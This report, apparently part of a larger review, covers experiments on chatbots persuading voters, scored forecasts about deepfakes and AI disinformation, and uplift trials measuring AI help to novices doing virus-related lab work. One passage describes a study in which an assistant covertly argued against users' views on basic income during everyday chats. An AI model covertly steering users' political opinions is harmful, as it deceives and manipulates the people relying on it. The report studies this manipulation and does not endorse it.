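A campaign can also gain by getting its existing supporters to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. The chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The chats changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but raised signing mainly among those who already had. Researchers who measure only opinions could therefore miss an effect on turnout. However, signing takes a minute and came straight after the chat, whereas voting takes more effort and may come weeks later.

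### Comparisons with human persuaders

The risk AI adds depends on how well campaigns can already persuade voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with real campaign videos in two experiments with 10,417 people and found them about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in newer experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots had become more persuasive than campaign videos. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20 points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Telling a model to use information did not always help, and it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, so the method from the British experiments may not suit every model.

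Chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) hired 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The advantage came from speed and volume. An AI model wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

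The same team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign held these conversations in spring, they would have little effect by November.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to discuss the subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into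 a conversation. Other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open chat moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

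The tenfold gap has at least three parts. First, many users never received the message. After five weeks only a third had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, but 40% still never received it. Counting only those whom the assistant tried to persuade doubles the effect to about 0.07. Second, the open chat came minutes before the final questions, while a covert mention might have come weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day, a similar calculation gives about 0.14. Third, the remaining gap, between 0.14 and 0.36, probably reflects a weaker covert message, since the assistant typically devoted 54 words to basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. This breakdown is rough, because people who brought up money or work on the last day may differ from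 the rest.

Users of the covert persuader were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, and it would have years rather than weeks to win users' trust.

### Deepfakes, labels and false denials

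Early experiments provided little evidence that fake video is uniquely convincing. Researchers showed 2,005 people versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama, some without the ending that reveals it is fake. They found no sign that the edited versions misled people, but many viewers came away unsure whether the video was real, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

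For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with a professional actor and presented the same kind of false scandal as video, audio or text. The video and text each deceived 42% of people and the audio 44%, according to the blog post *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the deepfakes lowered people's opinion of the politician they showed about as much as other fake news or an attack ad did.

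These results suggest that a single viewing of a deepfake added little to the risk from older kinds of lie. But they date from around 2021, and video generators have improved greatly since. The experimenters also showed their fakes to everyone in the group, so they could not learn whether a video spreads further than a written lie. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) offers some evidence on that. Most of the deepfakes it found reached small audiences, but highly realistic ones drew more engagement than most political categories.

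Labelling AI content is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed at best. In one of their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others. It was equally persuasive either way. This is unsurprising, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A label on a deepfake is more useful because it lets viewers know that the event did not happen, so the chatbot result does not show that such labels fail. They could still backfire if viewers come to expect them and mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

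Warning people that an AI is politically slanted may reduce its persuasiveness more than warning them that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so in this case the suspicion made people less likely to accept accurate information.

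Suspicion also helps politicians who lie about real evidence, an effect called the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports several experiments in which people read or watched evidence of a true scandal and then saw the politician call it fake. The false denial won back some support for politicians across the political spectrum. It was less believable against video than against a written report, but that could change if better deepfakes make people trust video less.

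### From the laboratory to the ballot

Field experiments on campaigning have found much smaller persuasive effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on whom Americans choose in a general election. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters, or when the campaign contacted voters early and measured the effect immediately, though these early effects later faded.

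Most of the effect measured in the laboratory can fail to carry over to actual votes. For example, one of two candidates in a state with a million eligible voters might advertise a persuasive chatbot a month before the election.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| See the invitation | 50% | 500,000 |
| Pay enough attention to hold a conversation | 0.9% | 4,500 |
| Believe it and switch to the candidate | 5% | 225 |
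| Still feel that way a month later | 40% | 90 |
| Vote | 65% | 59 |
| Stay switched after hearing the other side | 50% | 29 |

The second figure comes from Chen and colleagues, who advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages. The 5% is close to Carney's gain in Canada, the 40% is close to the share of the effect that remained after a month in the British experiments, and the other shares are invented.

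These 29 switches move the margin by 58 votes out of 650,000, or less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Yet if all million voters had the same conversation, the margin would move by two points, enough to decide many close races. The conversation is equally persuasive in both cases, but an experimenter can pay every participant to have it, while a campaign has to find willing people.

A skilled campaign might do better than this. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, a group that used early experiments to choose whom to contact gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have with the usual methods. Chatbots could make such experiments cheap to run. A campaign could also do worse, because people who volunteer to discuss politics tend to have firm opinions.

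Cost estimates depend heavily on the same steps. Chen and colleagues estimated that an extra vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. But they assumed that the ads would keep only 1% of their laboratory effect in real life and that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 12 experts they asked about the ads gave a median estimate of 14%. With that figure, an extra vote from ads would cost about $7, much less than one from the chatbot.

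A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have to recruit an audience. About half of American adults say they use chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Suppose one company served all of these people in the imaginary state and covertly moved 1% of them, the share Velez and colleagues estimated for the $1,500 proposal. With the same allowances for turnout and the other side's messages, the margin would move by half a point, more than fifty times as much as in the campaign example. This figure is very uncertain because the true effect in that experiment could easily have been zero, the researchers chose an issue on which opinions move easily, and no company has the whole market. Still, a weak message can matter more than a strong one if it reaches far more of the electorate.

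### A trial that would settle the question

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns have begun to hold AI text conversations with voters, sometimes to persuade them. One of these campaigns could run the missing trial. Suppose it texted 400,000 randomly chosen voters a few weeks before a contested general election and 5% replied. It would then randomly assign half of the 20,000 who replied to a persuasive conversation and the other half to a chat about something else. After the election, a separate survey firm would ask both groups how they had voted, and public records would show who had turned out.

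If the persuasive conversation won over 5% of people and 40% of that effect lasted, the groups would differ by two percentage points. With 10,000 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference, though they would need more people if many ignored the survey. The reply rate would matter just as much, because if only 5% replied, a two-point effect on them would raise the candidate's support among everyone texted by only 0.1 points. If far more people replied and the effect lasted, conversational persuasion would work at scale. A second trial would have to test whether it still worked when both sides used it.

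### What a laboratory effect can justify

A regulator with only a laboratory result can conclude that AI is able to change the minds of people who talk to it for several minutes. Estimating how many votes it changes also requires knowing how many people have such conversations and how long the effect lasts. Companies hold much of the information on how common these conversations are. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of US conversations with its Claude model in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

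The laboratory effects are large enough to justify requiring other companies to publish similar figures. They also justify regular audits, in which outsiders ask a chatbot the same political questions each time and check whether its answers have begun to lean one way. Both measures are cheap, and an audit could catch covert persuasion before an election. Banning political conversation with chatbots would need much stronger evidence, because it would also stop people from getting accurate answers about candidates and policies.

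## How forecasts of AI disinformation turned out

Since 2018, researchers, officials and journalists have warned that deepfakes would disrupt elections, while a smaller group of sceptics has said they wouldn't. Enough elections have passed to compare both groups' forecasts with events, but usually only roughly, because most forecasters never said how likely the harm was, when it would happen or how to recognise it.

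### A bet with clear terms

In June 2018, some researchers who study AI and its effects on society bet cocktails on whether a deepfake video about a political candidate would draw more than 2 million views by the end of the year before anyone debunked it. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), an IEEE Spectrum report reposted on the blog climateerinvest, describes the bet. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that one would. The candidate could be running anywhere in the world, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), which quotes WIRED.

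No such video emerged, so Crootof lost. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected that November's US midterms.

The bet's terms were clear enough that people who otherwise disagreed could have agreed on who won. But the terms measured reach, and a video can reach 2 million people without changing a vote. They also excluded fakes made by simple editing. Valley News reported that in 2019 more than 3 million people viewed a real video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, that someone had distorted in this way to make her speech sound slurred. That video would not have counted even if it had appeared before the bet's deadline.

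The bettors did not state probabilities either. Someone who accepts an even bet that an event will happen presumably thinks it is at least 50% likely, but the stake here was a cocktail, and people also make bets that small for fun.

### How to score a forecast

Anyone can score a forecast that comes with a probability, a deadline and a clearly defined event. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

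(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Suppose one person had put the chance that a deepfake would visibly change the result of the 2024 US presidential election at 80%, and another had put it at 5%. None did, so *o* is 0, and the two forecasts score 0.64 and 0.0025. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

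Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by saying what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating or playing down a danger therefore worsens the expected score.

A single outcome can give the less accurate forecast a better score. Suppose ten elections each have a 20% chance of serious disruption, and forecasts are graded by Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability, where lower is better. If the first election passes quietly, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and the correct forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If two of the ten elections are eventually disrupted, forecasting 20% every time averages 0.16 and forecasting 5% every time averages 0.18.

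Settling a disagreement between two forecasts takes fewer elections when the forecasts are far apart. Two quiet elections in a row are about 23 times as likely if the chance of disruption at each is 5% as they are if it is 80%. It would take more than 60 quiet elections to favor 0.1% over 5% as strongly. That smaller difference can still affect whether a modest precaution makes sense, since a measure like the testing rule in the earlier example is worth adopting if the chance is above 0.4%. The quiet elections so far are therefore strong evidence against confident forecasts of disaster, but weak evidence about whether modest precautions were worth taking.

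### Warnings without a number

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote the article that did most to shape the debate about deepfakes, which appeared as a draft in 2018 and in the *California Law Review* in 2019. In a passage quoted by the University of Virginia, they argued that public debate already suffered from "truth decay" and that deepfakes would make this "significantly" worse. They did not say in that passage when this would happen, and there is no agreed measure of truth decay.

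In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, at first holding back the most capable versions partly because people might use them to generate misinformation. It warned that this was possible but did not estimate how likely it was or how much harm would follow. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was mildly reassuring about the smaller versions, but few people had yet had access to the largest.

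Several warnings before the 2020 US election had a deadline but did not specify clearly what would happen. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution expected deepfakes to feature in the election "in some way", according to Motionographer. *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy* (Raterink, 2021) found that synthetic media had very little impact that year. Perhaps the only notable case was a disinformation campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter that used a fake persona with an AI-generated face. Villasenor was therefore right in the narrowest sense, but a sceptic could cite the same case as evidence that synthetic media mattered little in the election.

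GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn* reported that experts also called deepfakes a likely "grave threat" to the 2020 election. "Likely" is a rough probability, but a threat can be grave even if no harm follows. Benson, in *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, described a fake video of the Democratic candidate going viral at 2 pm on the day before the vote, but said only that this was "within the realm of possibility". Three years later, McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, reported that political experts feared operatives could use last-minute deepfake ads to turn an election. None of these statements lets a reader distinguish a 1% chance of harm from a 50% chance.

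In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and said AI was amplifying the problem. The two years ended in January 2026, but the ranking is still almost impossible to check, because someone would have to add up the harm from misinformation and compare it with the harm from other risks, such as wars and extreme weather.

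Surveys from the same period found widespread worry among both the public and AI researchers. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites one in which 84% of people across eight countries were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. In another, 86% of AI researchers were seriously concerned that AI would help falsehoods spread, and 79% that people would use it to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. People can reasonably worry a great deal about a 5% chance of something terrible, so an election that AI disinformation did not disrupt does not prove the respondents wrong.

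### The claim that AI would make 90% of online content

The most precise of the famous forecasts also had some of the weakest evidence behind it. In 2022 the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote that experts estimated as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". Harrison's article on the news site Futurism quoted that sentence but turned it into a firm prediction in the headline, *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*.

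Matt Klein, who writes a newsletter about trends, used the figure in 2024 until a reader questioned it. He then traced it from Futurism back to Europol (Klein, 2024), which had attributed the estimate to unnamed "experts". Pierznik (2022), in *We're all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight*, had noted that Europol's report drew on other books and articles, so the number was probably second-hand even there. Many people who later cited it thought they were citing a police agency's research.

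The forecast is hard to check, even with a number and a deadline, because "online content" could mean web pages, videos, social media posts or all of them together, and "as much as" allows any lower figure. The best available check is a survey by Graphite, a search marketing company, described in UTS (2026). AI had generated 14% of the articles that ranked in Google search, and humans had written 82% of those that the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity brought up. AI's share of everything published is probably higher, because search engines and chatbots tend to favour human writing, but 90% was far too high for the articles people are likely to find.

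### The sceptics' forecasts

Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, assessed deepfakes twice in 2020. In a July report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, he expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make but thought detection could keep them "largely at bay". He saw custom-built fakes from skilled groups as the greater threat. He did not consider deepfakes an imminent danger, but ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact* quotes him as saying society "should invest in defenses anyway".

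In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that AI would have modest effects at best on misinformation, because people who want misinformation can already find plenty and more supply does not give anyone more time to read it. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar argument about how hard it is to distribute falsehoods. After the 2024 elections, they asked whether better tools would eventually make AI disinformation more effective, and answered "We don't think so."

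These forecasts are reasoned more carefully than most of the warnings, but they are just as hard to check. "Modest" has no agreed size, and none of the sceptics gave a date by which they would admit to being wrong. The experts in CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* (2020) did have a deadline, and they were right that a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt that year's vote. They also feared that the mere existence of deepfakes could damage the election, but nobody has been able to check whether it did.

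| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Crootof: a political deepfake passes 2 million views before anyone debunks it | End of 2018 | Did not happen |
| 2018 | Chesney and Citron: deepfakes make truth decay significantly worse | None | Nobody can measure it |
| 2019 | Villasenor: deepfakes feature in the election in some way | November 2020 | Barely true |
| August 2019 | Experts in GigaLaw: a grave threat to the election | November 2020 | Very little impact |
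| May 2020 | Experts in CNET: a candidate deepfake is unlikely to disrupt the vote | November 2020 | Correct |
| July 2020 | Hwang: detection can keep crude deepfakes largely at bay | None | Wrong by 2024 |
| 2022 | Europol's unnamed experts: AI makes up to 90% of online content | 2026 | Far too high where anyone has measured |
| 2023 | Simon, Altay and Mercier: modest effects at best | None | No visible effect on election results |
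| January 2024 | World Economic Forum: misinformation is the most severe short-term risk | January 2026 | No agreed measure |
| December 2024 | Kapoor and Narayanan: better tools will not make AI disinformation more effective | None | No visible effect on election results |

None of these ten forecasts included a probability that the event would happen. Six had a deadline, but of those only Crootof's bet was about an event that observers could easily have agreed had or had not happened. Most of the ten also mixed up separate claims about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, what effect that would have, and when.

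### Capability

Early warnings about AI disinformation were most accurate about what the technology would be able to do. In 2018 Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting faked media, described what would follow once an average person could make a realistic video of the president saying anything. Iron Mountain Daily News' *‘Deepfake’ videos latest move in high-tech election deception* (2018) quotes him as expecting such videos in that year's midterms and the 2020 election. He was too early, but ordinary people can now make them. Scientific American's *Clicks, Lies and Videotape* was also right that later tools might create scenes from scratch instead of altering existing footage.

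*Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a report for a NATO research centre published that May, underestimated the technology in several ways. Hwang called the models "puppets" that would rely on human scriptwriters for the foreseeable future, but within a few years language models could write a persuasive script themselves. He also expected fakes of celebrities and politicians to work best, because models needed many recordings of a person to imitate them. But in 2024 a deepfake scandal in South Korea involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims (Raza, 2026, *The Deepfakes We Missed*). More than 80% of the suspects police identified were minors, and hardly any of their victims can have been famous.

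Raza reports that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught most of the deepfakes in the 2024 elections, while automated detectors caught few. Hwang had based his forecast about detection on the plausible argument that when many people use the same tool, engineers have many samples on which to train a detector, so the most common fakes should be the easiest to catch. But he acknowledged that a detector can also fail on fakes from tools it has not seen, and new tools kept appearing.

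Hwang did foresee that easy-to-use apps would spread the technology. He also warned that people who fixated on fake video might overlook large numbers of chatbots posing as real people. That warning looks more perceptive now that experiments have shown how well chatbots can persuade.

### Volume

The predicted flood of election fakes did not appear in 2018, 2020 or 2024, at least in public, and the sceptics' case looked strong through 2024. But in EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), European fact-checkers reported growing amounts of AI-generated disinformation. US campaigns' spending on AI ads also rose from under $50,000 in 2024 to $187 million in 2026.

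Hwang's claim that detection would hold back crude fakes failed most clearly, because detection is of little use against an ad that a campaign runs under its own name and a television station agrees to show. Kapoor and Narayanan never predicted that campaigns would use little AI, and in 2024 they found campaigns using it mostly to improve their own material. But they explained the low number of deceptive fakes by arguing that AI saved forgers little money and did not help them reach anyone. That explanation gave readers no reason to expect the surge of 2026.

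*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of propaganda in Taiwan and India, offers a different explanation that fits 2026 better. It found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tended to use AI openly, or to flatter their own side, because a hidden or hostile fake could bring legal trouble and damage their reputation. If reputation was holding campaigns back, their restraint could end as soon as they thought their voters would tolerate AI. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg that campaigns had hesitated over ethics and over how their own party's voters would react. By October 2026 they seem to have worried much less, since more than 70% of the AI ads had no disclaimer and many attacked opponents.

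Most of the growth in AI content may have little to do with politics. EDMO's *AI Slop* (2026) quotes the journalist Jack Brewster, who wrote that people had braced for AI's impact on elections but that it had "gone predominantly commercial".

### Effect

The sceptics have been more accurate about elections. No deepfake has visibly changed a result, though small effects would be hard to detect. Simon, Altay and Mercier were also right to doubt that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more persuasive, since tailoring added less than half a point in the large British chatbot experiment.

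One of their arguments was that AI can make both reliable news and misinformation more appealing, and most people read far more reliable news. For AI to favour misinformation on balance, they argued, it would have to increase misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. They noted that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies. The argument would be weaker in a country with little trustworthy news. It also sets a high threshold for harm, because misinformation could decide a close election even if AI helped reliable news more overall.

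The sceptics' biggest omission was chatbots that form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, an idea they called "entirely speculative" in a footnote and declined to discuss. Experiments have since shown that a conversation with a chatbot changes minds more than a written message does. The sceptics' conclusion may still hold, because covert persuasion had very little effect in the eight-week trial.

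People who warned about deepfakes were right to expect serious harm, but mostly wrong about who would suffer it. Raza reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Better detection or more reports could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake. Simon, Altay and Mercier had warned in 2023 that fear of political misinformation might draw attention away from sexual deepfakes and scams.

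Deepfakes may also have had political effects that vote counts do not capture. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Tuquero that AI had not driven two major falsehoods of the 2024 campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's hurricane relief. But one of the Purdue University researchers who tracked deepfakes that year thought they had stirred up hostility between the parties "seemingly quite effectively". Few forecasters had said how to measure such an effect, so it is unclear whose forecasts it supports.

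### Timing

Most of the alarming forecasts were years too early. Farid expected deepfakes in the elections of 2018 and 2020, but they didn't become a routine part of American campaigns until 2026. InformationWeek reported that 2018 had been quiet, then warned that this could change by the next election. In October 2026, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) gave a similar warning about the midterms in its headline and recalled that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election".

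Experts said in 2018 that a disaster was "not a question of if but when", a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline. Forecasts that give a probability for each election can be tested. Someone who gave each of the five US federal elections from 2018 to 2026 a 50% chance of being visibly decided by a deepfake should have put the chance that none would be at only 3%. With a 5% chance for each election, that figure rises to 77%. Both calculations assume that the elections are independent and equally risky. Someone who thinks the danger grows as the tools improve should give each new election a higher probability, and would learn more from the absence of a decisive deepfake in 2024 and 2026 than from its absence in earlier elections.

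According to Solender's headline in the last weeks before the midterms, the "nightmare" of AI attack ads was coming true. The number of ads did surge, but the party that ran most of them lost heavily. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported the same surge but more cautiously wrote that its effect on the election was yet to be seen.

### Whether the famous warnings are a fair sample

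People remember the most dramatic warnings, which are unlikely to represent what experts thought. Journalists have a reason to quote the most vivid prediction, and editors can make it stronger, as Futurism did with Europol's prediction. Sceptics then have a reason to refute the most extreme examples. Simon, Altay and Mercier open with a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon", which is much easier to dismiss than the view of the experts CNET consulted in 2020.

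Lists of past panics have the same weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan go back to 1912, when a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph of someone without their consent. The history is useful, but a list of only the fears that came to nothing cannot show how often such fears come true. A complete list would include the warnings about sexual deepfakes, which were correct.

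Sceptics also made mistakes, though theirs are easier to forget. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and argued that nobody would be fooled because the public had heard so much about them. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed this view. Giles was wrong that nobody would be fooled, since at least one person believed the Biden robocall.

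A fair test would collect every forecast that met a fixed rule before anyone knew the outcomes, such as all those about deepfakes on a public forecasting site. Until someone does that, the record can show that particular people were wrong, but not that experts who warn about AI are usually wrong.

The harm from a misdirected warning is easier to document. Raza sorted 389 papers on detecting deepfakes by the threat they addressed. Of these, 276 (71%) dealt with videos of public figures, and only one dealt with sexual images that people make of their peers. Raza argues that researchers prepared for a disaster that did not happen and should now change their priorities. Alarm about elections explains only part of the imbalance, because researchers cannot lawfully share collections of child abuse images as they share videos of politicians. The keyword search also found few papers from security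 conferences, which may have published more on other threats. Even so, it is hard to believe that so much detection research should have focused on politicians.

### How to score a warning that people heed

If people act on a warning and the harm doesn't occur, the forecaster does worse on a simple Brier score, even if the warning is the reason it didn't occur. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting what will happen both with and without a precaution. The experts GigaLaw quoted nearly did so when they called deepfakes a threat to the 2020 election unless the media adopted strict policies for telling real videos from forgeries, but they didn't give a probability for each case or say which policies would count as strict.

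Suppose a forecaster gives a country's election a 40% chance of disruption if platforms do nothing and a 10% chance if they label fakes within an hour. If the platforms do label them and the election is quiet, the 10% forecast scores 0.01. The 40% forecast gets no score, because nobody saw what would have happened without the labels.

Elections in countries without fast labelling can show what might have happened without it. If one of ten such elections is disrupted, the 40% forecast averages a Brier score of 0.18, which is worse than the 0.09 a 10% forecast would have averaged. That would be a reason to think the forecaster had overstated the danger. If four of the ten were disrupted, the 40% forecast would match the observed rate. The comparison can mislead if the countries in most danger are also the quickest to adopt labels, so anyone judging the forecast would need to compare countries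 that faced similar risks beforehand.

Forecasters can also predict steps that come before the harm, such as the number of requests for fake images of candidates that AI companies will refuse, or the number of cloned-voice calls that regulators will trace. These forecasts can be scored even if precautions prevent the harm.

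## Tests that look for danger before harm occurs

Researchers can look for signs of danger in an AI system before it has hurt anyone. They can ask a model the questions an attacker would need answered, give it a harmful task in a simulated setting, or run an uplift trial, which compares people who use the model with people who don't. They can also study near misses, in which a system did something dangerous but no serious harm followed.

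### From a test result to a harm

Anyone who cites such a result as a reason to act is also assuming that several further steps would follow.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else must be true for harm to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model answers expert questions correctly | Someone with bad intentions can ask the right questions, spot wrong answers and do the practical work, and could not have managed without the model |
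| Uplift trial | People do better at a related task with the model | The task resembles the dangerous one, attackers resemble the participants, and the released model's safeguards fail |
| Simulated task | The model can carry out a harmful action, or will try to | Real targets are as weak as simulated ones, and the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Near miss | The model took a dangerous action in the real world | The conditions come up again, and next time nothing stops the harm |

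The probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose a group planning an attack must get through four steps and has a one in ten chance at each. It will succeed, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. If a model doubles the group's chance at one step, it will succeed twice in 10,000. Critics who call the risk tiny and advocates who say it has doubled are both right. How much to spend on prevention depends on how many groups try and how much damage a success would do, which no test of the model can measure.

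### Eight weeks in a laboratory

AI models answer many biology questions better than experts do, but growing a virus also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

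The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

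The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked.

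These P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. The usual two-sided test would give values about twice as large, so the results for growing cells are suggestive at best. After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

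### What the trial can exclude

The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. The confidence interval for the main result includes both AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters and AI multiplying it by two and a half. If just two more AI users had finished, their group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The results clearly refute these predicted rates, since 27% of the AI group would have been about 21 people and only four succeeded. But the results are consistent with the prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate, because a ratio of two is well inside the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling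 of the odds of success.

The trial can therefore reassure someone who would act only if mid-2025 models made the average beginner five or ten times as likely to succeed, but not someone who would act on a doubling.

The conditions were also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones, but they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. An attacker might be more determined and skilled than the average participant, and a single success could cause a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

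### Written plans and later models

Earlier uplift studies mostly tested planning on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI gave 100 biology experts and students questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. Those who could use GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those who could not, but the difference was not significant. Before the 2025 trial, published studies of practical laboratory work were rare, and each was very short or had at most ten participants.

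Beginners seem to have struggled to turn the models' knowledge into results. The models gave them useful instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. A model's high score on a knowledge test is therefore weaker evidence about what a beginner can do with it than about what an expert could do.

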